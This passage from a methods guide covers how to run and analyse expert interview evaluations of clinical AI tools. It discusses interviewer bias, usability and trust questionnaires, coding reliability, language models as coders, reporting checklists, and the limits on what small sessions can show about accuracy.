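The simplest remedy is an independent interviewer. Dell and colleagues recommend that interviewers distance themselves from the design as far as possible, as SATURN did by using outside researchers. Such an interviewer can truthfully say, "I didn't build this, and criticism won't offend me." Someone from the expert's own profession may be better still. Dell and colleagues describe a small study by Vatrapu and colleagues in which Indian students gave more feedback on a website to an Indian interviewer than to an American one. An outsider may miss technical points worth following up, but a developer can watch from another room and send questions during a short break. An independent interviewer does not help much if the expert already knows the team well.

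Hiding who made the tool removes a stronger cue. When the interviewer claimed neither video, 47 of 50 students chose the better one. Dell and colleagues doubt that a team can often remove every sign of its connection to a tool, and consent forms usually name the institution. It is more practical to hide authorship while experts compare printed answers and reveal it afterwards. Interviewers can also easily avoid the words "our" and "new".

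Experts can rate the tool before they discuss it, as they did in both the AICare study and the study by Pakianathan and colleagues. The interviewer's reactions then cannot affect the ratings, although the demonstration may already have influenced them. An expert who hands the rating form to the developer, or knows that the developer will go through it with them, has good reason to rate the tool generously. It is better to have the expert submit the form online while the interviewer is out of the room.

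Another remedy is to ask for the tool's worst failure. The guide by Pakianathan and colleagues includes the question "What could be problematic about using a tool like this?", which is a start, but experts can answer it with general worries about privacy or over-reliance and never mention the tool in front of them. Asking "What was the worst thing it did today?" lets experts be cooperative by criticizing the tool. However, this question leads them toward criticism, and nearly everyone will find something, so a team cannot count the answers as evidence that the tool is bad. The team can check each reported failure against the log and ask what would have happened to a patient if someone had acted on it.

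Warning experts that a tool is unreliable may also make them more willing to criticise it. Düvel, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System for Antibiotic Therapy in Sepsis (KINBIOTICS)*, told 19 intensive care physicians that the recommendations of their pilot system were probably not yet reliable. The physicians then judged its antibiotic recommendations for five patients, at admission and again when laboratory results arrived. They rejected 83 of the 180 recommendations on which they gave a verdict, and one physician called a recommendation "an absolute no-go". It is unclear how much the warning contributed, because every physician received it and the model did perform poorly. The same physicians unanimously found the design, which the warning had not covered, pleasant and easy to understand, though this praise may have been deserved.

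### Paired alternatives

Interviewers can also ask experts to choose between two versions made by the same team, so that loyalty to the team does not favour either. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026) used this method in interviews with 11 intensive care and emergency clinicians in March and April 2025. The clinicians saw three pairs of mock alerts, which advised replacing a saline infusion with another fluid for certain infected patients. They chose one alert from each pair and explained why.

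| Pair | Version A | Version B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Buttons to accept or reject the change | The system has already changed the order, and the clinician must cancel to reverse it | 10 of 11 preferred A |
| Evidence | Short message | Explanation with a link to the research | 7 preferred B, and 2 wanted a short message with a link |
| Source | Names an AI algorithm as the source | Same advice without mentioning AI | 8 preferred B |

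Only the first result, the preference for accept and reject buttons, is clear-cut. If the clinicians had chosen at random, ten or more would have preferred the buttons less than one time in 100, but eight or more would have preferred the alert without AI about one time in nine. Darla and colleagues add that every clinician saw the pairs in the same order, and that the versions in a pair differed in several ways. In the control pair, for example, the wording of the action changed along with the choice. A team could easily fix both problems by varying the order and changing one feature at a time.

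Clinicians' choice between versions also does not show which one works better. Darla and colleagues point out that clinicians may miss or ignore optional alerts, so the design they prefer could lead to fewer correct orders. Some preferences are a poor guide to what a team should build. Clinicians may prefer an alert that does not mention AI, but they and their patients could reasonably expect to know where a recommendation came from. Because the team supplies both versions, the comparison cannot show whether clinicians want the alert at all.

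The remedies work best together. A small team would probably benefit most from using an interviewer from outside the project, collecting private ratings before the discussion and asking for the worst failure. None of these requires a second tool or any deception.

### The System Usability Scale

Developers often add standard questionnaires to the interview. On the SUS, people rate ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The odd-numbered statements are favourable and the even-numbered ones unfavourable. Scoring takes three steps:

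1. For each odd-numbered statement, subtract 1 from the answer.
2. For each even-numbered statement, subtract the answer from 5.
3. Add up the ten results and multiply the total by 2.5.

Suppose a pharmacist fills in the form for the drug-information tool:

| Statement, in brief | Answer | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. I would like to use it often | 4 | 4 − 1 | 3 |
| 2. It is needlessly complex | 2 | 5 − 2 | 3 |
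| 3. It is easy to use | 4 | 4 − 1 | 3 |
| 4. I would need technical help to use it | 1 | 5 − 1 | 4 |
| 5. Its functions fit together well | 3 | 3 − 1 | 2 |
| 6. It is too inconsistent | 3 | 5 − 3 | 2 |
| 7. Most people would learn it quickly | 5 | 5 − 1 | 4 |
| 8. It is cumbersome | 2 | 5 − 2 | 3 |
| 9. I felt confident using it | 3 | 3 − 1 | 2 |
| 10. I had to learn a lot before I could start | 2 | 5 − 2 | 3 |

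The points add up to 29, and 29 × 2.5 gives a score of 72.5. This score is not a percentage, and it does not mean the pharmacist succeeded at 72.5% of anything.

Mixing favourable and unfavourable statements protects against people who agree with everything. Someone who answers 4 throughout gets 3 points for each odd-numbered statement and 1 for each even-numbered one, a total of 20 points, which converts to a score of 50. It does not protect against politeness, because a person who wants to please can read each statement and choose the kinder answer. The mixture also causes mistakes. If the pharmacist misread statement 8 and answered 4 instead of 2, the score would fall to 67.5. The AICare researchers warned participants that some statements were negative, which is worth copying.

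Statement 9 of the SUS is about confidence in operating the system, but a pharmacist evaluating an AI tool may take it to mean confidence in the answers. The interviewer can explain the difference beforehand, in the same words to everyone. In the 75-minute protocol, the SUS form belongs next to the trust rating at minute 40, before the planted error.

### Trust and workload questionnaires

Trust in automation scales measure how much people say they trust a system by having them rate a set of statements. Jian, Bisantz and Drury published a widely used one in 2000. The version in the AICare study has 12 statements, such as "I can trust the system", rated from 1 to 7. Five are negative, so a researcher reverses their scores by subtracting each answer from 8.

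Some of the statements are hard to answer after one session. Clinicians rated whether the system's explanations faithfully represented its reasoning, which the screen does not show. They also rated whether they were unsure about when the system was reliable and when it might fail. A clinician who has seen five cases should be unsure, but saying so lowers the trust score. Teams using such a scale should read the individual answers as well as the total, and ask about any that seem odd.

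The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) measures how demanding a task felt. People mark a line for each of six aspects: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. The performance line runs from good to poor, so a high mark is bad on all six. In the full version, people also compare the aspects in pairs to show which contributed most to the workload, and researchers use these comparisons to weight the score. Many studies leave this step out, so researchers should state which version they used.

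NASA-TLX workload scores are most useful when the same people do similar tasks with and without the tool. Pakianathan and colleagues made this comparison and found an average score of 24.5 with the AI summaries and 27.4 without, a difference that was not statistically significant. Yet 15 of the 16 participants said in the interviews that the summaries were valuable for coping with the amount of data. The summaries may have helped in ways that six ratings could not measure in so small a study, or some of the praise may have been polite. In a session with no comparison, there is little reason to include NASA-TLX, and the few minutes it takes are better spent discussing the worst failure the expert saw in the tool.

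## Analysing and reporting the sessions

After the last session, a team has voice recordings, screen captures, a log of prompts and outputs, and the interviewer's notes. It should analyse them together, because using only a transcript would lose most of their value. For example, if an expert says "yes, that's right", the team needs to see the tool's output to tell whether the expert confirmed a correct answer or accepted a wrong one.

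### Linking remarks to outputs

The simplest way to keep the data together is a table with one row for each remark, showing the time, the output on the screen, what the expert said and what they did next. In *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools*, Gautam, Choi and colleagues (2026) recorded 15 researchers thinking aloud as they used AI literature tools. They set up one account for each tool to preserve the logs of what participants did. An interview team can do the same and match the logs to the recordings by time.

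Another column should show whether the output was correct. Someone who has not heard the session should fill it in using trusted reference sources, because hearing an expert confidently approve an output could sway their judgement. They should judge each statement separately, since a five-sentence answer may contain one error, and mark a statement "unclear" if the sources disagree. They should also judge outputs the expert never commented on, because errors that nobody mentioned are also findings.

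The invented fragment below comes from a session with the drug-information tool in the 75-minute protocol. A pharmacist has asked whether a patient on simvastatin, a cholesterol drug, can take the antibiotic clarithromycin.

| Time | Statement on screen | Correct? | What the pharmacist says and does | Codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21:04 | Stop simvastatin during the course of clarithromycin | Yes | "Stop the simvastatin, yes, that's what I'd tell them" | Accuracy: judged right |
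| 21:20 | Azithromycin is also contraindicated with simvastatin | No | "Azithromycin as well? Hm. Same family, I suppose" | Accuracy: judged right, with doubt |
| 21:31 | The same statement | No | Clicks the citation, and the page jumps back to the top. "Where's it gone?" Does not try again | Usability: citation link fails. Reliance: tried to check, then accepted |
| 21:50 | The whole answer | In part | "It's got references, so I'd trust that" | Stated trust: favourable |

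Azithromycin is related to clarithromycin but hardly affects the enzyme that breaks down simvastatin, so the second statement is wrong. From the transcript alone, an analyst would probably record two favourable judgements of accuracy, a small complaint about a link and a favourable remark about trust. The table shows that the pharmacist accepted an error after a broken link stopped them from checking it. The broken link may therefore have affected safety, and the team would miss this if it sorted the remarks under three headings and lost their order.

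Coders could reasonably disagree about the remark at 21:20, which contains both doubt and agreement. A written rule can settle such cases, for example "code doubt whenever the expert questions a statement, even if they then accept it".

### Codebooks and reflexive thematic analysis

Most teams analyse interviews with some form of thematic analysis, in which they code the material and look for patterns across it. Braun and Clarke point out in *One size fits all?* that the name covers several methods with conflicting assumptions. In one group, which they call coding reliability approaches, the aim is to code accurately. Early on, the team writes a codebook that defines each code, and at least two people apply it independently. The team then measures how far the coders agree and settles remaining differences by discussion.

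Braun and Clarke's own method, reflexive thematic analysis, has no codebook. The analyst reads the material and takes notes, codes the material, drafts themes from the codes, reviews the themes, defines and names them, and writes the report, often going back to earlier steps. The method treats the analyst's perspective as a resource, so one person can do the analysis. Braun and Clarke consider agreement scores meaningless here, because there is no single correct coding for two people to agree on.

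A fixed codebook suits claims that involve counting or comparison, such as how many experts doubted a correct answer. Reflexive thematic analysis suits questions about meaning, such as why clinicians are reluctant to follow a tool's advice. Morton, Santillo and colleagues (2025) used it in *Promoting the implementation of clinical decision support systems in primary care* to analyse 23 interviews about a tool that recommends asthma treatment. One researcher led the analysis and kept a log of possible interpretations, and colleagues commented on the themes. One theme was that clinicians doubted whether recommendations were appropriate, especially when they could not see how the tool had produced them. This theme links doubt to unexplained recommendations, which suggests that explaining them could help. "Trust" alone would be a topic, and Braun and Clarke list confusing topics with themes among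 the common faults of published work. Evaluation papers that group experts' comments under "accuracy", "usability" and "trust" are summarising topics, which can be useful to developers but is not reflexive thematic analysis.

Other methods, such as framework analysis, fall between these two. In framework analysis, which researchers developed in the 1980s for applied social policy research, a team uses a structured set of codes but can add themes later and does not usually measure agreement. This method is probably the best fit for most expert interview evaluations because they have questions set in advance and a deadline. The team can still measure agreement on the few codes it intends to count.

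The analyst's perspective affects the findings even when the coding is careful. Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, reanalysed 16 interviews with clinicians and AI experts in the Netherlands. Two of the researchers had already analysed them to find out what information clinicians need about AI tools. This time, the team started with codes from the European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI, rearranged the material into five themes and then applied ideas from social studies of science. They found that clinicians come to understand a tool by experimenting with it and largely leave responsibility to institutions. Both sets of findings can be sound, but evaluators who interview experts only about how useful a tool is will probably not learn who clinicians think should answer for its mistakes.

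### Cohen's kappa

Two coders can agree often by chance, particularly if they apply a code to most of the material. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Suppose two coders decide whether the code "stated trust" applies to each of 100 segments of transcript. They agree on 80 segments, and each applies the code to 70. These totals allow only one arrangement:

| | Coder B applies the code | Coder B does not | Total |
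|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A applies the code | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Coder A does not | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

If both coders had applied the code at random to 70% of segments, they would both have applied it to 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of them and both left it out of 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. The agreement expected by chance, *P*ₑ, is therefore 0.58. The observed agreement, *P*ₒ, is 0.80, so

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

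The coders thus achieved about half of the possible agreement beyond chance. Landis and Koch's widely used scale, which *Exploring the potential of large language models in nutrition behavior prediction* reproduces, labels values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", though these labels are only conventions.

Kappa depends on how common the code is. If two coders agree on 80 of 100 segments and each applies the code to 50, kappa is 0.60. If each applies it to 90, kappa is −0.11, which is worse than chance. Very rare codes have the same problem, and in a short session the rare codes, such as "expert notices a wrong answer", are often the most important. Teams should report kappa for each code, together with the percentage agreement and how often each coder used the code.

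Small samples also make kappa uncertain. In the example above, a rough 95% confidence interval runs from 0.34 to 0.71. MeasuringU's *Assessing Interrater Reliability in UX Research* gives a case with a kappa of 0.73 and an interval from 0.47 to 0.99. The true uncertainty is larger for interviews, because remarks by the same expert tend to resemble each other.

A high kappa also does not show that the coding is right. Two developers who hope their tool is trustworthy may both code "that's quite nice" as trust. At least one coder should come from outside the development team, and both should finish coding before discussing differences.

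### The evaluator effect

Finding usability problems is harder than coding, because analysts are not given a list of segments to judge. Different people who analyse the same interface or sessions report markedly different problems, which usability researchers call the evaluator effect. In *The evaluator effect*, Hertzum and Jacobsen (2003) reviewed eleven studies of three common methods, including thinking aloud, and found that average agreement between two evaluators ranged from 5% to 65%. The effect appeared among both novice and experienced evaluators, in both simple and complex systems, and for both cosmetic and severe problems.

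These percentages measure any-two agreement. For each pair of evaluators, researchers divide the number of problems that both found by the number that at least one of them found, then average the results over all pairs. If one evaluator lists 10 problems and another lists 8, with 6 in common, they found 12 different problems in total and their agreement is 50%. According to MeasuringU, Hertzum and Jacobsen considered kappa but found it unsuitable. Calculating it would require the number of problems that both evaluators missed, which nobody can count.

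Evaluators can report very different problems even when they watch the same recordings. In *The evaluator effect in usability studies* (Jacobsen, Hertzum and John, 1998), four evaluators analysed four videotaped sessions and found 93 problems. Only 20% were found by all four, and 46% were found by just one. *What you get is what you see* (Hertzum, Molich and Jacobsen, 2014) repeated the exercise with 19 experienced professionals and recordings of five users. Nine of the professionals watched moderated sessions, and each reported on average a third of the problems that the nine found together. For problems that at least one of them considered critical or serious, the average was half. The ten who watched unmoderated sessions did no better. In a smaller check, MeasuringU's *Does Thinking Aloud Reduce the Evaluator Effect?* reports that 14 of 29 problems were each found by only one of four evaluators.

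The number of problems a paper reports therefore depends on who analysed the sessions and how many experts took part. The discovery formula above includes only the number of participants. Adding a second analyst takes no more of the experts' time, and an analyst is often easier to find than another specialist. Hertzum and Jacobsen recommend using several evaluators, though this reduces the effect of who does the analysis without removing it.

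They also blame vague goals, vague procedures and vague criteria for what counts as a problem, and a team can make all three more precise in advance. For an AI tool, the team might count a problem whenever the expert fails to do something they intended, misreads an output, accepts a wrong statement, rejects a correct one or asks for help. Without such criteria, a developer may put a problem down to the expert's mistake, while an outsider blames the design. The analysts then list problems separately, merge their lists and report in the paper how many problems each of them found alone.

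### Severity ratings and counts

Severity ratings help developers decide what to repair first. Typical scales rate a problem as minor, serious or critical, depending on how much it disrupts the task. Evaluators also disagree about severity. In the 1998 study, each of the four evaluators chose the ten worst of the 93 problems, and no problem appeared on all four lists. In the 2014 study, of the problems that several evaluators reported, 24% in the moderated sessions and 30% in the unmoderated sessions received a critical rating from one evaluator and a minor rating from another.

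Several people should therefore rate each problem separately, and the team should average their ratings or discuss the widest differences. Problems in health tools need two ratings, one for the disruption to the expert's work and one for the possible harm to a patient, with a clinician giving the second. The broken citation link in the fragment above would get a low rating for disruption and a higher one for harm. The team should also keep severity separate from frequency. Only one of the five SATURN doctors noticed that the form had no entry for a night-time dose, but that is weak evidence of how much harm the gap could do.

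Counts such as "4 of 6 experts" are less misleading than "most experts", and much less misleading than "67%", which suggests a larger sample. Even if the six were a random sample of their profession, the result would be compatible with a true share of anywhere from 22% to 96%. Counts also need the right denominator. In Morton and colleagues' think-aloud sessions, eight of the 16 clinicians looked only at the training module, six only entered invented patient data into the tool and two did both. Only eight could therefore have run into a problem with data entry, so reporting two cases as "2 of 16" instead of "2 of 8" would make the problem look half as common.

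Experts who say nothing about a point have not necessarily agreed or disagreed with it, so a paper should report how many experts raised the point unprompted, how many raised it only when asked, and how many never discussed it. It should also report what experts said separately from what they did, because four of six may say that they would check the sources when only one opened a source during the sessions.

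### Contrary cases and selected praise

A team can easily make almost any tool look good by choosing which remarks to quote. If six experts each make 30 evaluative remarks and only one in ten is favourable, the team still has 18 favourable remarks, and a paper may have room for only ten quotations. The team may do this without intending to mislead, simply because they remember the praise better. *Discourse Variations Between Usability Tests and Usability Reports*, a case study that compares what users said while thinking aloud with what evaluators later reported, calls for more research on evaluators' conscious and unconscious biases.

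The best protection is to look for contrary cases, meaning remarks or actions that do not fit a finding. For each finding, the analyst collects the rows in the table of remarks that contradict it and reports them beside the rows that support it. *Consolidated criteria for reporting qualitative research (COREQ)* (Tong, Sainsbury and Craig, 2007) compared 22 earlier checklists for qualitative research. Nine included an item on contrary cases, and only three included one on agreement between coders.

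Morton and colleagues report contrary cases well. After describing clinicians who found the asthma tool helpful, they quote a nurse with about 20 years' experience who said that it had not influenced any decision. They also label every quotation with the participant and the type of interview. In think-aloud sessions with invented patients, some clinicians seemed to regard the tool's recommendations as instructions to follow. In later interviews, clinicians who had used the tool with real patients regarded its recommendations as options. Readers could not have seen this difference without the labels. The difference suggests caution about expert interview evaluations, which nearly always resemble the think-aloud sessions.

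The team can take three further steps to avoid quoting praise selectively. It can number the experts and put the number beside each quotation, so that readers notice if all the compliments come from one person. It can publish the coded remarks as a supplement, if the experts consent. It can also check what was on the screen when an expert praised an answer, as in the fragment above, where the warmest remark followed an error.

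### Language models as coders

Coding transcripts is slow, so researchers have tested whether large language models can do it. In *Investigation of the Inter-Rater Reliability between Large Language Models and Human Raters*, Borse, Subramaniam and Rebello (2025) had two OpenAI models code audio transcripts for physics education research. In *Large language models for thematic analysis in healthcare research*, Hill, Dahil and colleagues (2026) used a two-hour focus group in which seven patients and members of the public discussed a proposed AI tool for encouraging physical activity. The closest material to an expert interview is in *Large Language Model–Assisted Thematic Coding in Medical Education Research* (DeRegnaucourt, Jennings and colleagues, 2026), where four medical students discussed an AI tool they had used to practise clinical cases. *Automating Motivational Interviewing Coding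 in Adolescent Substance Use Prevention* compares an AI coder with two people on counselling conversations.

| Material | AI coder | Agreement with human coding |
|---|---|---|
| Physics education transcripts, four themes | GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 | Kappa above 0.6 for three themes and moderate for one, after tuning of prompts and settings |
| Focus group of patients and public, 10 codes | ChatGPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and QualiGPT, a coding tool based on ChatGPT | 93.5% on average, kappa 0.34 |
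| Focus group of medical students, 49 codes | GPT-4o | 96% on average, mean kappa 0.71 |
| Counselling conversations | One AI coder | Kappa 0.66 to 0.91 for the commonest categories, 0 for complex reflections, which the AI coder never identified |

The agreement percentages make the models look better than they were, because most codes do not apply to most passages, and the models and the human coders easily agree on leaving them out. In the medical students' focus group, GPT-4o applied a code 151 times, and in 57 of those cases (38%) the human coders had not applied it. GPT-4o also missed 28 of the 122 codes that they had applied. In the patients' focus group, the AI coders found only 30% of the codes that a panel of researchers had applied.

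People did not do much better on that focus group. Two analysts who worked without seeing the panel's coding found 34% of its codes, and their mean kappa was also 0.34. The panel reported a kappa of 0.93 between its own members, but one of them had reviewed the other's coding instead of coding independently. Matching a human coder may therefore be a low standard, and a team that reports a kappa should explain how independent its coders were.

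The kinds of error matter more for expert interviews than the averages do. GPT-4o sometimes treated features that students had only suggested as things they had experienced, missed when a remark continued an earlier idea, and read too much into tone. When experts think aloud, they constantly suggest features and leave sentences unfinished, and they refer to the screen with words such as "this" and "it". The transcript of the fragment above does not show that "Where's it gone?" was about a citation, so the team should give the model the whole row, including the output on the screen.

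Models did worse when they had to invent the codes. DeRegnaucourt and colleagues judged 42% of GPT-4o's 137 codes unreasonable, and the model produced no equivalent for 21 of the 49 human codes. Hill and colleagues tested three AI systems, and only one came close enough to the human analysts to pass. Of the passages the systems offered as evidence, 1.2% were missing from the transcript or did not support the code. *Generative Artificial Intelligence for Qualitative Methods in Health Research* (Gierbolini-Rivera, Silva and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 42 studies and reports agreement often above 80% for descriptive themes but only about 30% for culturally nuanced ones. Both figures match those of a single ChatGPT-4 study that the review cites, so they may not be typical. *The use and methodological reporting of large language models in qualitative research* (Kempny, Frings and colleagues, 2026)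 found agreement between 36% and 99% across 75 studies.

The models in these comparisons date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably apply a codebook better. DeRegnaucourt and colleagues sensibly suggest that people write the codebook and the model apply it and propose further codes. The team can then check every code the model applied and a sample of the passages it left uncoded, and search the transcript for every quotation. It is also safer not to use the model behind the tool under evaluation, since it might accept its own wrong answers, as the expert did. Experts must first agree to let an outside company process their words.

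### What COREQ and SRQR ask for

Two checklists help authors report interview studies. COREQ, by Tong and colleagues, has 32 items. Eight concern the researchers and their relationship with the participants, such as who did the interviews and what participants knew about the interviewer. Fifteen concern the design, including recruitment, refusals, the interview guide, recording and saturation. The other nine concern the analysis and findings, including the number of coders, the source of the themes, and whether authors label each quotation, for example with a participant number, and describe diverse cases.

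*Standards for Reporting Qualitative Research (SRQR)* (O'Brien, Harris and colleagues, 2014) lists 21 broader items that suit any qualitative method. The items cover why researchers chose their approach over the alternatives, as well as limitations, funding and conflicts of interest, which COREQ leaves out. Completing a checklist does not guarantee a good report. In one completed copy in the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's data repository, the spaces beside context and limitations are blank.

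COREQ suits studies with a codebook. For reflexive thematic analysis, Braun and Clarke (2024), in *Supporting best practice in reflexive thematic analysis reporting in Palliative Medicine*, recommend their own guidelines, RTARG, instead of either checklist. They object, among other things, to asking participants to confirm the findings, because this assumes an outside standard for judging whether the analysis is accurate. Morton and colleagues nevertheless used COREQ with reflexive analysis and produced an informative report.

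Both checklists predate today's language models. Fehring, Frings and colleagues (2025), in *Extension of the Consolidated Criteria for Reporting Qualitative Research Guideline*, note that only one COREQ item applies to language models at all, the question about what software the researchers used to manage the data. They are developing an extension, COREQ+LLM, but it covers models that researchers use as research tools. An evaluation also has to describe the model that the experts were judging. The DECIDE-AI guideline covers AI decision support in early clinical use, a later stage than most of these interviews. For an expert interview evaluation, authors should add at least the following:

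| Subject | What COREQ and SRQR ask | What to add for an AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Software for managing data; instruments for collecting it | Provider, exact version, dates, settings and searched sources, and any change between sessions |
| Cases | How researchers selected participants, and in SRQR also documents or events | Where the prepared cases came from, who chose them, whether that person had already seen the tool's answers, and which cases the team dropped |
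| Interviewer | Relationship with participants, assumptions and interests; in SRQR also conflicts of interest | Whether the interviewer or a coder built the tool or works for its developer, and whether the experts knew |
| Correctness | Nothing | Who judged the outputs, against what source, and how many were wrong |
| AI coding | Software for managing data | Model, version, settings, prompts and human checks |

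The report should state the interviewer's tie to the developer separately, because that tie can bias participants' responses. COREQ asks about the interviewer's interests in the research topic, but an author who wrote the software could answer "interested in clinical AI" without mentioning that. Morton and colleagues state that participants knew the interviewers were involved in the study and that the interviewers encouraged negative views. Mingels and colleagues go further and say that more than half of their team works in a department that is generally optimistic about AI.

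Researchers often leave out details of how they used AI to code their data. Of the 75 studies that Kempny and colleagues reviewed, 56 reported no model settings. *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency*, a 2026 interview study, shows that these details take up little space. One paragraph gives the dated version of Gemini 2.5 Pro and the temperature for each step, from 0.2 for the first coding to 0.6 for suggesting themes, and a supplement contains the exact prompts.

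## Judging what the sessions show about accuracy

Papers on expert interview evaluations often report that the experts found a tool's answers accurate. Such a remark is an impression, however carefully the team records and codes it. To estimate accuracy, a team has to define a set of outputs, score a sample of them against a reference standard and count the errors. Most interview sessions do none of this. In *Exploring the Potential of Ambient AI for Inpatient Documentation*, for example, junior doctors discussed AI-written notes from a simulated ward round. One called the tool "quite impressive", and another thought doctors would have to review everything it wrote. Both may be right, but a reader cannot learn from their remarks how many notes contained an error.

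### What a session without errors rules out

Suppose a tool gets a share *e* of its outputs wrong, and an expert sees *n* outputs picked independently at random and recognises every error. The chance that all *n* are right is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. A tool that is wrong 10% of the time gets through 10 outputs without an error 35% of the time, so a perfect run of 10 is quite compatible with a 10% error rate. A tool that is wrong 26% of the time manages it only 5% of the time. After 10 correct outputs, the expert can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 26%. Setting (1 − *e*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives the upper bound for any number of outputs:

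1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 20 or more outputs, this is close to 3 divided by *n*.

| Outputs seen, all correct | Upper bound on the error rate | Chance of seeing a fault that affects 2% of outputs | Chance of seeing a fault that affects 10% of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 6% | 27% |
| 10 | 26% | 18% | 65% |
| 20 | 14% | 33% | 88% |
| 50 | 6% | 64% | over 99% |
| 300 | 1% | over 99% | over 99% |

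A fault that affects 2% of outputs would occur about once a day in a drug-information service that handles 50 questions a day. An expert who reviews 20 outputs has a two in three chance of not seeing it. If the expert finds one wrong output in 20, the observed error rate is 5% and the upper bound on the true rate rises to 22%.

### Why real sessions do worse

These figures assume independent outputs, but experts in the same study often see the same ones. If six experts each judge the same three stored answers, their 18 judgements cover only three outputs, and the upper bound is 63%, compared with 15% for 18 independent outputs. Questions within a session also resemble each other, because experts ask follow-up questions about the same drug or disease. Survey statisticians allow for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of outputs in each group and *ρ*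 is the correlation within groups. If five experts each ask four questions and *ρ* is 0.3, the 20 outputs are equivalent to about 10.5 independent ones, and the bound rises from 14% to about 25%.

The outputs are rarely a random sample either. The developers choose the prepared cases, and the experts choose the rest. Some experts ask about common problems, which the literature covers well, while others choose difficult ones to try to make the tool fail. The error rate in the session could therefore be lower or higher than in ordinary use, and the team can't tell which.

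Experts also miss errors. If an expert recognises only half of them, the upper bound doubles, so 20 apparently correct outputs are compatible with an error rate of up to 28%. Experts probably recognise a smaller share of errors outside their speciality. A kidney specialist may spot a wrong dose for a dialysis patient but accept an equally wrong dose for a newborn. Without a reference standard, the expert must rely on memory, and earlier sections described experienced clinicians who accepted wrong advice from an AI system.

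### Omissions

Missing information is a particular problem because nothing on the screen points to it. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) collected comments from 10 physicians on 147 AI summaries of patients' notes. They coded 71 comments as positive, 46 as reports of missing information and only 5 as reports of invented or wrong information. One physician noticed that a summary had left out a patient's kidney transplant assessment, which was in the notes. Kahl and colleagues warn that missing information is harder to detect than invented information, so 46 is probably an undercount.

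Reviewers confirm many more omissions when someone points to possible ones. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) trained a model on clinicians' past summaries to predict which sentences in a patient's notes a clinician would include. They then listed the sentences that an AI summary had left out. Two clinicians each reviewed the ten highest-ranked candidates for 25 summaries, and at least one of them confirmed an average of 5.6 omissions per summary. Kahl's physicians, who had no such list, reported fewer than one for every three summaries. The two studies used different tools and kinds of summary, and reviewers are more likely to agree that something is an omission when it is suggested to them. But the gap is so wide that unprompted reviewers probably overlook many omissions.

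The evidence is mixed on whether omissions are harder to catch than errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which physicians caught planted omissions about as often as factual errors. Fox and colleagues also tested language models that check clinical notes. When the models compared a flawed note with its correct version, they scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content, where 0.5 is chance, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. They did better when they first listed the facts in the consultation and then looked for each one in the note. An interview team can borrow this method by asking a clinician who has not seen the tool's answer to list what a good answer must contain. The expert then checks the answer against the list.

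### What sessions can show

One clear example from a session is enough to show that a kind of error exists, and sessions can also help explain it. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, reviewers described each error they found in the AI's summaries. In 15 cases, the model had filled in a redacted part of the original note, for example by writing "headache". These errors come partly from how the notes were prepared for the test, which an error rate alone would not have shown.

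Experts can also judge how serious an error is. One physician in Kahl's study reported that a summary described a patient's narrowed heart valve as moderate when the notes said severe. A layperson might see only a one-word slip, but the error could change the patient's treatment. To make such judgements comparable, an interviewer can use the scale in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, where physicians rated each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could cause if left uncorrected.

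Sessions can show how experts check an answer, including what they look up first and when they give up. This is useful to developers even if every answer in the session is right.

### The 2023 interviews about systematic reviews

Yun, Trikalinos and colleagues (2023), in *Appraising the Potential Uses and Harms of Large Language Models*, interviewed 16 experts in systematic reviews, which gather and assess all the studies on a question by a set method. The team gave three language models the titles of recent reviews from Cochrane, an international organisation that produces such reviews, and asked for summaries of the evidence. The models were ChatGPT and two smaller ones trained on scientific text, Galactica and BioMedLM. None received the underlying studies, so they wrote from what they had learned in training.

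The models produced 128 outputs, and the researchers picked six that showed typical features. Each expert saw two of the six, chosen at random, and a third output on a review they had recently worked on. The third output deals well with the problem of speciality. For example, one professor could say that the model had cited evidence and drawn conclusions that the professor's own team had not.

All 16 experts found at least some of the outputs almost indistinguishable from real reviews at first glance, although half of them had contributed to more than 100 reviews. On closer reading, they noticed invented references, strong conclusions without evidence, and no assessment of bias in the underlying studies. They agreed that the models were not ready to produce systematic reviews directly. A guideline developer wanted to trace each figure back to the trial it came from, and another expert pointed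 out that verifying every number might take more time than the tool saved.

The interviews could not measure accuracy because each expert saw at most three hand-picked outputs, and Yun and colleagues state that the study was not an evaluation of the models. The team's own comparison of the outputs with the published reviews is closer to an evaluation. In the 128 outputs, they recorded 107 instances of contradiction, either within the output or with the Cochrane abstract, and 27 instances of agreement with the abstract. In one output, the model concluded that mindfulness improved the well-being of students and junior doctors. The Cochrane authors considered this effect unconfirmed, but an expert who read only the output would have had no reason to object.

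### What later tests found

One of the 16 experts, a clinical researcher, thought AI would be most valuable for finding papers and putting their data into tables, but was unsure whether this was realistic. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* reports a later test of otto-SR, a system that does both. On 32,357 citations from five reviews, otto-SR found 96.7% of the relevant studies, compared with 81.7% for human researchers, and was about as good at excluding irrelevant ones. On 4,495 data points, it was correct 93.1% of the time, compared with 79.7% for the human researchers. The reference standard for the data points came from a blinded check of the original reviewers' extractions, so otto-SR was not penalized for correcting their mistakes.

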